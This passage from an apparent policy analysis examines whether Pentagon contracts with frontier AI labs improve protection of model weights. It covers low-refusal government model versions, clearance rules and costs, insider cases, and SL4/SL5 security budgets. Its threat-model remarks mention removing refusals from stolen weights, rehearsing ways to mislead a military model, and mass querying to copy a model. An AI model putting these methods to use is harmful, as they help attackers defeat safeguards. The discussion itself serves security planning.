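The formula treats every copy as equally valuable, but a government copy may be an older model, which is worth less to a thief, or a special version, which may be worth more. Commercial models refuse many requests about weapons, hacking and surveillance that are part of an intelligence agency's normal work. By January 2026, according to the District Court, the terms for the department's version of Claude allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. These terms don't change the weights, but a model that refused such tasks would be useless for them, so Anthropic presumably also trained Claude Gov to accept more of them.

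The contract paper that OpenAI disputes contains the clearest written request for a version that refuses less. It calls for testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the paper is a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Intercept also quoted the department's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, as saying that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". In these statements, neither OpenAI nor Bliss denied that the department wanted such models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards.

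OpenAI says that it is not giving the department models with their "guardrails off" and that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software. Google accepted looser terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Those settings may be filters outside the model, and changing them would then not alter the weights.

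A government version that refuses fewer requests would help some thieves more than others. A state with good AI researchers can train the refusals out of a stolen commercial model, so the government version might save it only a little work. Criminals without those skills would gain more, because the model would be ready to use. If a lab has trained a version on military data, the model may also reproduce pieces of that data when prompted the right way. A foreign intelligence service would want that data far more than a model with fewer refusals. If it had the exact version the military uses, it could also practice ways to mislead the model.

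Weaker monitoring of government copies adds only limited value to stolen weights, because much of a lab's monitoring runs outside the model and a thief who takes only the weights escapes it whichever version he steals. Monitoring matters more while the model is on the host's systems. Because Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov's risk scores, only the host can notice an employee who misuses the model or sends it thousands of questions to train an imitation.

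Some government restrictions make that kind of copying harder. In September 2026 an official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had no interface through which programs could send requests. This was inconvenient for anyone building AI agents, but it also meant that a dishonest user could not easily automate large numbers of questions.

### Whether classified networks are safer than the labs

Defenders of these sales can answer that the government site is much harder to steal from than the lab. The most sensitive government networks have no connection to the internet, and their users have been through government background checks. No published estimate puts a whole lab above roughly SL3, while RAND's top level is modeled partly on the protection of Top Secret intelligence. On this view, 2 percent is far too high for the government site. If the true figure were 0.1 percent, the total risk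 in the example would be 10.1 percent, and the contract would reduce total risk if it cut the lab's own risk to just under 9.9 percent.

This is a good answer to the claim that government copies greatly increase the danger, but it can't show that the copies make the model safer. The lab keeps its own copy of the weights after the sale, so even a theft-proof government site would leave the risk at 10 percent. Any reduction has to come from better protection at the lab.

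The comparison also depends on the network. GenAI.mil is approved for sensitive but unclassified data, and the department planned it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, as Vincent reported. Those users can reach the model only through a chat window, so their number is a poor guide to who could copy the weights. But the argument for isolation doesn't apply to the portal, because it is not an isolated classified network. Copies of a commercial model in Amazon's government cloud are less of a concern, because Amazon already runs the same model for businesses and one more accredited site may add little risk.

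Insiders have also stolen from classified networks. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied many secret files from the NSA's systems before he left the country in 2013. Three years later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had taken from the agency, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used one of them to lock computers around the world. Model weights would be harder to steal because the file is so large, but a portable drive can hold several terabytes. Officials who store weights on such a network would have to add copying limits designed for files much larger than documents.

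The department's move to several suppliers could also expose more than one company's model to the same break-in. Anthropic wrote in its complaint of March 2026 that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. By September, users of the military's Maven system were working with ChatGPT and Grok instead, according to Vincent. If the weights of both models are in one data center, a thief could steal them together, whereas stealing them from the labs would take two separate break-ins.

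## Security clearances paid for by the government

Installing a model on a classified network, maintaining it and supporting its users usually requires a security clearance. The government investigates the staff who do this work and pays for the investigations. A lab could not buy the same checks, because private companies cannot search the government's files on people. Whether the investigations make the core weights safer depends on which employees the government investigates.

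A lab needs two kinds of clearance. A facility clearance is a finding that the company may access classified information, and a personnel clearance is the same finding about one person. An engineer who brings a personnel clearance from an earlier job still can't see classified information at the lab until the lab has a facility clearance.

### Clearing a company

The National Industrial Security Program governs classified work at private companies, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs it for the Defense Department. Under the current rule (eCFR, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*), a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. That need can arise before there is a contract, since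 a bidder may have to read classified documents to write an offer.

DCSA then checks that the company exists under US law, operates in the United States and has a record of honest dealing. Officials also review foreign ownership, control or influence, and refuse the clearance if they think it is strong enough to harm the national interest. A company can sometimes sign an agreement that limits what its foreign investors can do. This review matters to labs because they raise billions of dollars from investors around the world.

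The senior manager responsible for the site, the security officer and the head of the insider threat program need personal clearances at the same level as the company's, though one employee can hold the last two posts. For other powerful executives and major shareholders, DCSA can either require a clearance or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. A research chief with access to every model the lab has trained might therefore never go through a background investigation, if the board could state that the post had no influence over classified work.

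A company with a facility clearance still needs separate approval from DCSA to store classified documents, and the most sensitive intelligence must also be kept in an accredited secure room.

A cleared company must inspect itself at least once a year, and the senior manager certifies the result. Two other duties could help protect model weights. The company must tell the FBI about possible espionage "at any of its locations", which would cover a spy in the commercial research office as well as one on a classified project. It must also run an insider threat program, which RAND lists among the measures for SL3. The program has to protect classified information, so a lab could limit it to cleared staff. But the program draws on personnel, security and computer records that the lab keeps for everyone, so a single company-wide program may be easier to run.

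DCSA spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for its Top Secret clearance. It finished before the company's break with the Defense Department on 27 February 2026, so the vetting must have begun by late August 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not name the sponsor or explain why the vetting took so long. Checking the executives probably accounts for only part of the time, because in late 2025 the whole process for one person in a high-risk position took about seven months. Much of the rest may have been spent on ownership and paperwork.

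DCSA can end the clearance once the company has no more classified work, and the department has moved nearly all of Anthropic's classified work elsewhere. However, the court noted in August that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive settings, which might be enough to keep the clearance.

A lab can't use its clearance to attract private customers, because the rules forbid companies from mentioning their clearances in advertising, except in advertisements for jobs that require a clearance.

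### Clearing a person

A lab can request a clearance for an employee only if the person needs to see classified information to do a job under a classified contract. According to eCFR rules, the lab must keep its requests to a minimum and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". It can't request clearances for its storage engineers just because they would be good targets for foreign spies.

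The employee fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, debts and foreign contacts, and provides fingerprints and proof of citizenship. Investigators automate record checks where possible and conduct interviews when needed, and some agencies add a polygraph test. If early checks find nothing bad, the government can grant temporary access for up to a year while the investigation continues. The government then decides whether to grant the clearance. Even with a clearance, the employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement and may see only the classified information the job requires.

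Cleared employees then undergo continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking official records for events such as an arrest and staff follow up the alerts. They must also report certain foreign contacts, and the company must report any sign that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit a cleared employee.

The lab learns very little from the investigation. Its security officer reviews the questionnaire only for completeness, and may not share the answers inside the company or use them for anything else. The government tells the lab whether it has granted, denied, suspended or revoked the clearance. After a suspension, the lab must cut off the employee's access to classified information at once. The rule doesn't cover model weights, but a sensible lab would cut off access to those too. These notices give the lab a warning that no private background check could provide, but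 only about the few employees who hold clearances.

### What the government pays

DCSA (2025) lists the current prices for its investigations, which took effect on 1 October 2026. Ordering an investigation requires an agreement between government agencies, which a company cannot sign, so DCSA bills an agency. For defense contractors, that agency is the Defense Department.

| Part of the process | Price | Who pays |
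|---|---|---|
| Review of the company | Not on the price list | The government |
| Top Secret investigation and decision | $6,240 per person | The Defense Department |
| Secret investigation and decision | $735 per person | The Defense Department |
| Extra checks abroad, if needed | $990 per person | The Defense Department |
| Continuous vetting | $94.80 per person per year | The Defense Department |
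| Security officers, training, records and self-inspections | Depends on the company | The lab, which may recover some of it through its prices |

For a lab with 200 employees who hold Top Secret clearances, investigations cost about $1.25 million ($6,240 each), and continuous vetting adds about $19,000 a year. Over five years the government pays $1.34 million, or less than $270,000 a year. Priority service and foreign checks for all 200 would raise the five-year total to about $1.64 million. If the employees needed only Secret clearances, the five-year total would be about $240,000.

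The $1.34 million subsidy is two thirds of what the department had obligated to each lab under the 2025 defense awards, but it is tiny compared with a lab's payroll. If each of the 200 employees costs the lab $500,000 a year, together they cost it $500 million over the same five years. The lab's own expenses for the program could also exceed the subsidy. Five security staff at $200,000 a year each would cost $5 million over five years, nearly four times what the government spends on the investigations.

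Delay used to cost more than the fee. *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, a guide from the job board ClearedJobs.Net, cites official figures showing that Top Secret investigations averaged 57 days in early 2026, down from 163 in the spring of 2025. But the investigation is only one stage, and the whole process took 205 days for high-risk positions in the last quarter of 2025, against a target of 75. A traditional contractor may have to pay a new hire who cannot yet work on the contract. A lab can put the same person on commercial work while it waits, so the delay costs it less.

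Labs can also hire people whom the government has already investigated, because agencies generally accept each other's clearances if the investigation is still current. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic hiring such people, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA. Their knowledge of how foreign services recruit people may be worth more to the labs than their clearances. But a lab can hire them without a defense contract.

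### Who can copy a model

The employees best placed to copy a model are the ones who train, store and run it. They include the engineers who keep the training cluster working, the researchers who load snapshots for experiments and the administrators who control logins. Staff at the cloud companies that house the machines may also be able to copy it.

Most employees who need clearances work with the customer, like OpenAI's cleared staff on the military's classified networks. Certain executives and security officers also need clearances before the company can get its own. Some of these people surely have access to the core model weights, but no lab has published how many.

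The security value of the subsidy depends on how many of the cleared employees can copy the model's weights. Suppose that 500 people at the lab could copy them and that 40 of those people are among its 200 cleared employees. The government has then investigated 8 percent of the people with access. If an investigation halves the chance that someone steals the model, and all 500 were equally likely to do it beforehand, the risk of insider theft falls by 4 percent, for example from 3 percent a year to 2.88 percent.

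Investigating all 500 at the Top Secret price would cost $3.1 million, which either the government or a leading lab could easily afford. But the rules prevent it, because the lab may not request clearances for people who do no classified work, which is most of the 500, and many are probably not US citizens.

Foreign nationals generally cannot get clearances, and contractors must make every effort to keep them out of jobs that might involve classified information. In rare cases, the government gives a foreign expert a limited authorization for one contract if it urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no suitable citizen is available. This authorization does not cover Top Secret or intelligence information. A lab with government work therefore tends to assign citizens to it, while a more international staff builds the models.

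One of the best-known insider cases in AI involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked as an engineer at Google. The Justice Department announced charges against him in March 2024. According to the indictment, he moved Google's AI trade secrets from its network to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China. As a foreign national, he could not have held an ordinary clearance, so an investigation for classified work would not have caught him.

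### The recording device at OpenAI

The same was true of an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked at Meta before he joined OpenAI in July 2025. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that he had lived in the United States for more than a decade and had a green card.

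On 30 September, according to the criminal complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists the other allegations. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, but cameras showed him near it on several dates. He had used a workplace tool to ask about executives' locations and calendars. On 5 October he entered the room and seemed to look behind the television, and OpenAI's security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag that day.

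Prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee only with intercepting conversations, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) is among the early reports of the case. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached the model weights.

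The evidence of a foreign government's involvement is disputed. Prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been in frequent WhatsApp contact with Alfozan and was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a summary of reporting by *WIRED*. They also said the Saudi government had paid for his wife and son's tickets home. A judge kept him in jail in October as a flight risk but allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. The defense said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. The trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

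A clearance investigation would have covered some of this, such as close contact with a foreign official and an offer of work abroad. But Alfozan was not a citizen and worked on OpenAI's product team, so the company had almost no way to get him a clearance. Continuous vetting might not have helped much either, because it searches official records, not private messages, and would have depended on him to report the contacts.

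The Justice Department says the room was regularly used for talks about OpenAI's research and its dealings with the government. If the charge is true, an employee the government had never vetted nearly got recordings of those talks. OpenAI's own staff found the device, apparently without help from any clearance program.

### What an investigation can predict

A clearance investigation is better at finding known weaknesses than at finding spies. It can turn up debts, lies on the questionnaire, undeclared foreign ties or a criminal record, any of which might make someone easier to recruit. It also discourages people with something to hide from applying. But it examines a person's past, and a loyal employee can change after passing. Edward Snowden held a clearance when he copied NSA files. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow.

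Spies are also so rare that even a good test would mostly flag honest people. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and a screening process catches 80 percent of spies but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. For every 1,000 employees, it would flag about 50 honest people and, on average, 0.8 spies, so fewer than 2 percent of those flagged would be spies. A lab that dismissed everyone flagged would lose about 5 percent of its staff and could still miss the spy.

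Limiting what one person can do is often more effective than screening. Suppose 50 people can copy the weights and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one is a thief is about 4.9 percent. Screening that halves each person's risk would lower this to 2.5 percent. If the lab instead required two people to approve every copy, a theft would need two thieves, and the chance of having at least two is about 0.12 percent. The real figure would be higher, because one thief might recruit or trick a colleague, and an administrator might get around the rule. Still, the gap is wide enough that a lab should probably start with the two-person rule, which requires no clearances.

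Screening and access limits also work well together. Two vetted people are less likely to conspire than two unvetted people, and the two-person rule helps when vetting fails.

### Proposals to vet more of the staff

Several people, including Arnold, want the government to vet lab employees who do no classified work. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

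Sella Nevo, who helped write the RAND study, gives the most specific plan in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He wants the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to work with DCSA on a screening process for staff with access to sensitive AI systems. He thinks the process may need exceptions to employment law and cites nuclear power as a precedent. Nuclear plant operators must check the background of anyone who may enter sensitive areas alone, whether or not that person handles classified information.

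Nevo also wants faster clearances for key people in the industry so that agencies can share classified warnings with them. Sharing such warnings could solve part of the problem under the present rules. If an agency regularly briefed the people who guard a lab's weights on foreign operations against AI companies, those people would need classified information for a government purpose, and an agency could sponsor their clearances. The department could write these briefings into a contract for a few thousand dollars per person. This approach would still leave out non-citizens.

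The main objection to vetting is that the labs depend on foreign researchers. Dwoskin and colleagues report that five of the six technology leaders to whom President Trump gave national medals in October were immigrants. If vetting pushed researchers out of American labs, some would go to foreign competitors and take their knowledge of training methods with them. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, argued in April for a faster route to citizenship for such workers, which would also let more of them get clearances. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, propose matching the depth of the check to the risk of the job, so that labs could keep recruiting the best researchers from anywhere.

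Discrimination is the other concern. A check that treats foreign relatives or travel as a warning sign will fall hardest on immigrants, and most of the people it flags will be honest. Under US law, employers generally may not reject refugees or many permanent residents for not being citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A defense contract could therefore give a lab legal cover to restrict access to its core weights by citizenship, which would be unwelcome if it replaced checks on individuals.

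Both objections are weaker if fewer people can access the weights. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter limits on lab employees' access after Alfozan's arrest. If the lab with 500 people who could copy its model cut that number to 50, checking all 50 at the Top Secret price would cost $312,000. Most of its researchers, foreign or not, would not need the check.

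## Contract values against the cost of the highest security

Background checks on 50 people would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a tiny part of what a lab would have to spend to protect its weights from a foreign state. Nobody seems to have published a full budget for SL4 or SL5. The partial estimates cover different things, such as one company's yearly spending or a set of national facilities, so they can't be meaningfully added. But each is so far above the contract income that rough figures are enough to compare them.

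### The sprint and its one price

The largest published figure comes from Sella Nevo's plan for a national sprint to SL5, which the think tank IFP published. He wants the White House to coordinate the defense, intelligence and civilian agencies for two to three years in five programs:

- **Software.** The NSA would help labs search their code for weaknesses. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite unsafe code and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended.
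- **Hardware.** Agencies would share anti-tampering technology, fund more secure AI chips and trace where components come from.
- **Staff.** Besides the screening plan, labs would get help with controlling access to weights and with reporting threats against employees.
- **Facilities.** A feasibility study would lead to small prototype sites and then to full-scale SL5 data centers.
- **Operations.** Government hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter, and intelligence agencies would collect and share warnings of planned thefts.

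Nevo puts the cost of the full-scale data centers at "tens of billions" but gives no budget for the feasibility study, the prototypes or the other four programs. The government would own the data centers and run them with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Most of those tens of billions would probably go toward an ordinary data center. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) estimates that a 500-megawatt site with its own power supply costs $25 billion to $30 billion to build and equip, without any special protection against states. A lab that needs such a site anyway would only have to cover the extra cost of securing it. Nobody has published that figure. If it were 10 percent of the cost of a $25 billion site, it would be $2.5 billion.

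The extra cost depends heavily on timing. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Labs and cloud companies are building their largest sites now, so each year of delay raises the eventual cost.

### What one company might have to spend

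The only published figure for what SL5 would cost a single company seems to be a guess by Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), he guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said he had no well-calibrated estimate. Anthropic's projected yearly revenue was $19 billion in early March 2026. If its budget is about the same size, a third would be about $6.3 billion a year.

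That figure is probably too high for today's labs. Ladish was speaking in February 2024, when the labs were much smaller, and some of the work, such as designing a secure chip, costs the same whatever the company's size. He also didn't say how much of the figure was for equipment and how much for guards and security engineers.

RAND (2024) gives no dollar figure, but it found that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some thought a lab could not protect its weights unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, with some expecting almost no disruption and others expecting severe harm to legitimate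 work.

The best evidence of what SL4 costs is a decision by Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks, used to commit it to stronger security as its models improved. Anthropic published a new version on 24 February 2026, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares it with the old one. SL4 now appears only among the measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. The company had concluded that meeting some of its commitments alone would be prohibitively costly, because rivals that spent nothing on them would pull ahead. It kept its existing protections.

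### How many years it would take

Estimates of the time needed are more common than estimates of the money, though they also measure different things.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | One organization putting the SL5 measures in place | Years for some measures |
| Ladish | Research needed before anyone could reach SL5 | Up to five years from early 2024 |
| Thiergart | Giving US labs the option of SL5 | Within three years of May 2025 |
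| *SL5 Standard* | The same option, and then switching it on | 2028 or 2029, then six months |
| Nevo | Government programs to create the option | Two to three years |
| Dean | One leading lab moving from SL3 to SL5 with top-priority government help | About 12 months |

Several of these dates fall in 2028 or 2029, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates aren't independent. Ladish took his five years from RAND's work, Nevo helped write the RAND study, and Thiergart leads the group behind the *SL5 Standard*. All three have read the same list of measures and talked to many of the same experts.

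The shortest estimate comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario about the near future of AI. In the scenario, China steals a leading American model early in 2027, which leads the government to make security a top priority, and AI systems are by then doing much of the research. Without a theft or that much AI help, a lab would presumably take longer. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops, and they largely agreed that a company would need government help to reach SL5. Most expected it to take more than six months even if the government gave it top priority.

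A lab that received $10 billion tomorrow would still have to wait for the next generation of chips, because chip makers need years to develop the security features in the *SL5 Standard*.

### Contract income at three sizes

The table uses one fifth of a contract's value as an estimate of what a lab could spend on protecting its core weights. That share is generous, since the lab first has to pay for the contracted work. The table applies it to the $2 million that the Defense Department obligated to each lab and to the $200 million ceiling.

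The third size has no confirmed price, because the May 2026 agreements for classified networks have no public prices and the $200 million ceiling seems to be the largest public figure for a defense contract with a frontier lab. The table therefore uses a much bigger deal for ordinary software. *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal to supply Department of War* (Collins, 2026) reported in July that the department had combined its existing Oracle licenses into one contract. No lab has announced a similar deal, so this figure is an outer limit, not an estimate of the labs' actual income.

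| Contract | One fifth of it | Share of $6.3 billion (a third of one lab's budget for a year) | Share of $2.5 billion (extra cost of securing one site) | Share of $20 billion (a low reading of the national facilities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million obligated | $400,000 | 0.006% | 0.016% | 0.002% |
| $200 million ceiling | $40 million | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| $7 billion over ten years | $1.4 billion, or $140 million a year | 2.2% | 56% | 7% |

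Only the Oracle-sized contract comes close to paying for anything in the table, and it would take ten years to cover just over half of the security for one site. A lab that spent the whole $200 million on security would cover 8 percent of the cost for that site. To cover the full cost with one-fifth of a contract, the lab would need a contract worth $12.5 billion. To pay for a third of its yearly budget with the same share, it would need about $32 billion a year from the government, far more than Anthropic's projected revenue in March 2026.

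Even if the extra cost of securing a site were only $250 million, a tenth of the assumed figure, the $400,000 actually obligated would cover less than 0.2 percent of it. The $40 million ceiling would cover 16 percent.

Small sums can buy useful things at lower levels of security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an outside review of a lab's safety and security would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the most basic level, $1 million or more at the next level, and several million dollars a year for continuous checks. One fifth of the obligated money would pay for one basic audit. One fifth of the ceiling, or $40 million, would employ 80 security engineers for a year at $500,000 each. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team had a few dozen people in early 2024, so that amount could have doubled it at the time. A fully paid award could have helped a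 young lab finish SL2 or reach SL3.

Those levels are also far from SL5 in the attacker budgets they assume. In RAND's scheme, as Dean describes it, an SL3 attacker spends up to $1 million on an operation, an SL4 attacker up to $10 million and an SL5 attacker up to $1 billion. Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly cost about $1 billion. A lab doesn't have to match its attacker's spending, but a single state operation against it could cost five times the maximum value of its defense award.

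### Whether the labs are short of money

The labs could pay for much of this security themselves. Anthropic could raise the assumed $2.5 billion by selling shares worth less than 1 percent of its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion in March, would need to sell about 0.3 percent. Investors would not welcome the expense, but they have funded much larger ones.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. The paper puts the training programs of 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. On those projections, the extra cost of one secure site is about the same as the cost of training one model, and the site would serve several models. The full ceiling of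 a defense award would pay for between a fifteenth and a fifth of one training run, and the obligated money would pay for 0.2 percent at most.

Spending more also doesn't guarantee secrecy. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its designs, and Chinese spies still stole many of them, partly by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain. A lab with a large security budget would be vulnerable to the same approach if its suppliers had weak security.

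Competition is a more convincing explanation of why the labs have not bought more protection. Suppose two labs have equal budgets and one spends a third of its budget on SL5. Its rival can then spend 1.5 times as much on everything else, including research and computing. If both buy SL5, neither gains an advantage. IFP calls this a market failure, because a lab that invests enough to stop China's best state hackers risks falling behind the others, while the public bears part of the harm if it invests less. A defense contract hardly changes this. For a lab with a budget of $19 billion, an extra $40 million would reduce the rival's advantage from 1.5 times to about 1.495.

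Under Anthropic's new policy, a subsidy to one lab could improve security at another. According to Williams and Freund, the company promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that has clearly adopted more effective protection, if it can do so at a comparable cost. If the department paid Google to reach SL4, Anthropic might feel bound to match it. But Anthropic could also argue that its own cost was not comparable because it had no subsidy.

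### The cost in research speed

Strict security also slows a lab's work, a loss not counted in what the lab spends on security. *implications of the ai security gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety group Apollo Research, describes how researchers would have to wait for approval to run experiments or use new tools, and could not export much data in case it revealed the weights. They would also see fewer results from other teams and have limited use of the newest models as assistants. The author expects safety research to suffer most, since much of it consists of probing the most capable model available.

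Thiergart similarly thought that dividing a lab's staff into sealed compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would carry "prohibitive productivity costs". She also doubted that engineers would move to remote data centers. Her task force wants to adapt government practices to the industry and invent new ones where that fails.

Training across several data centers would be a particular problem. The *SL5 Standard* confines each group of machines that holds weights to one building, and data that exceeds its limit on outgoing transfers has to be carried by hand on encrypted drives. Labs that spread one training run over several sites might have to stop doing so or synchronize by courier, perhaps once a day. The standard lists this as an open question.

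It is also unclear whether a lab could serve customers from SL5 systems at all, as Thiergart acknowledged. If a lab with $19 billion of yearly revenue had to close its public service for a month, it would lose about $1.6 billion, eight times the ceiling of a defense award. The *SL5 Standard* avoids this problem by covering only training and internal use. Its main case is a lab whose models do most of its research and so earn it more in the long run through internal use than through sales of access. Such a lab could keep its newest model behind the strictest protection and go on selling older ones, so most of the burden would fall on its researchers.

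Even a modest slowdown would be hard to offset with contract money. If the rules made research 20 percent slower, a lab would be about two and a half months behind schedule after a year. It could spend the contract money on more computing power, but that money is a tiny fraction of what it already spends on computing.

Brundage disagrees with people he calls "security doomers", who think these costs are too high for any lab to accept. He accepts that stopping a capable state is extremely hard, but argues that it is sometimes worth the effort and that weights are a good thing to focus on. The Apollo author also thinks developers should accept the costs, because the alternative could be catastrophic. Neither view depends on whether the government is a customer.

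### What a small contract could bring besides cash

If the labs are not short of money, the small size of the contracts matters less than the other support that comes with them, because the government has expertise and legal powers that no private company can buy.

Staff vetting is the clearest example of how a contract could be worth far more to a lab than its price, although present rules limit government vetting to people who do classified work. The *SL5 Standard* leaves open whether private screening can ever be enough for SL5, and suggests that labs may need classified contracts, information sharing or new laws to go further.

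A lab also can't easily tell whether it has reached SL5, because the only convincing test is an attack by people as good as a state's best hackers. Ladish thinks governments have the best attackers, while most of the best defenders work for technology companies. Commercial testers also cannot legally plant spies among a lab's staff or tamper with its suppliers. Nevo proposes that the NSA attack a lab's storage systems every quarter and that the lab have to fix the weaknesses the NSA finds. The lab might learn more from this than from $40 million of ordinary security spending. The department could write such tests into a $2 million contract.

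The 2025 agreements did not go that far, judging by the released text. In the clause The Intercept quotes, the threat briefings were to "inform development / release of technologies", which describes help with building useful products. An official could still have passed on a warning about a planned theft without outsiders knowing.

Contract deadlines may also help, because a security team has a stronger case for funding when it can point to a date in a contract than when it can cite only a hypothetical theft. In a separate study of compliance rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, RAND found that regulators use "carrots and sticks" to change companies' incentives. If the department announced now that its 2029 contracts would require chips with SL5 features, chip makers would have a reason to start designing them. This kind of requirement costs the government little at first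 and could prompt private spending many times larger than the contract. None of the four awards is known to contain such a requirement.

Incentives other than purchases could be worth more than the contracts. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a certain security level. A 500-megawatt data center running all year uses about 4.4 billion kilowatt-hours, so a discount of one cent per kilowatt-hour would save its owner about $44 million a year. That is slightly more than the lab could set aside from a fully paid $200 million award.

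The argument from know-how still lacks an example. Anthropic had worked with defense and intelligence agencies for about two years when it admitted the limits of its security in August 2026. Those contacts may have helped it in ways it cannot disclose, but they had not raised its security to the level where this argument would matter most.

### Direct public money for SL5 research

The government could instead pay for SL5 research directly, but so far it seems to have paid for very little, and no federal grant for this purpose appears to be public. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for its study that defined the levels. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group that wrote the *SL5 Standard* is a project inside a nonprofit and has more than 50 participants from labs, government and other companies. The security chiefs of leading labs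 have contributed their time.

Officials have mostly helped by bringing people together. NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data center security in July, where Thiergart presented the SL5 work and a RAND researcher spoke about a standard for SL3. Some existing public research could also help. DARPA runs its TRACTOR program to make older software safer, and Nevo wants to extend that work to the software AI labs use.

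IAPS considers important defenses against state attackers to be underfunded, including protection against the theft of secrets through a chip's electrical signals. It wants DARPA to appoint two new program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains, and suggests prizes and small-business grants as other sources of funding.

The labs are doing some of this research themselves. Anthropic promised in its roadmap ambitious projects to reach unprecedented levels of security, and on 2 April 2026 it announced that it had started them. A company has less reason than a public agency to share its results.

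Shared research would also give each lab more benefit from a small budget. The department has obligated about $8 million to the four labs together. At the assumed one-fifth share, each has $400,000 to spend on its own security. If an agency put the same $8 million into research that all four could use, each lab would benefit from the full amount, 20 times as much. The department would get no AI prototypes for that money, and each lab would still have to install whatever the researchers invented, which would slow its work.
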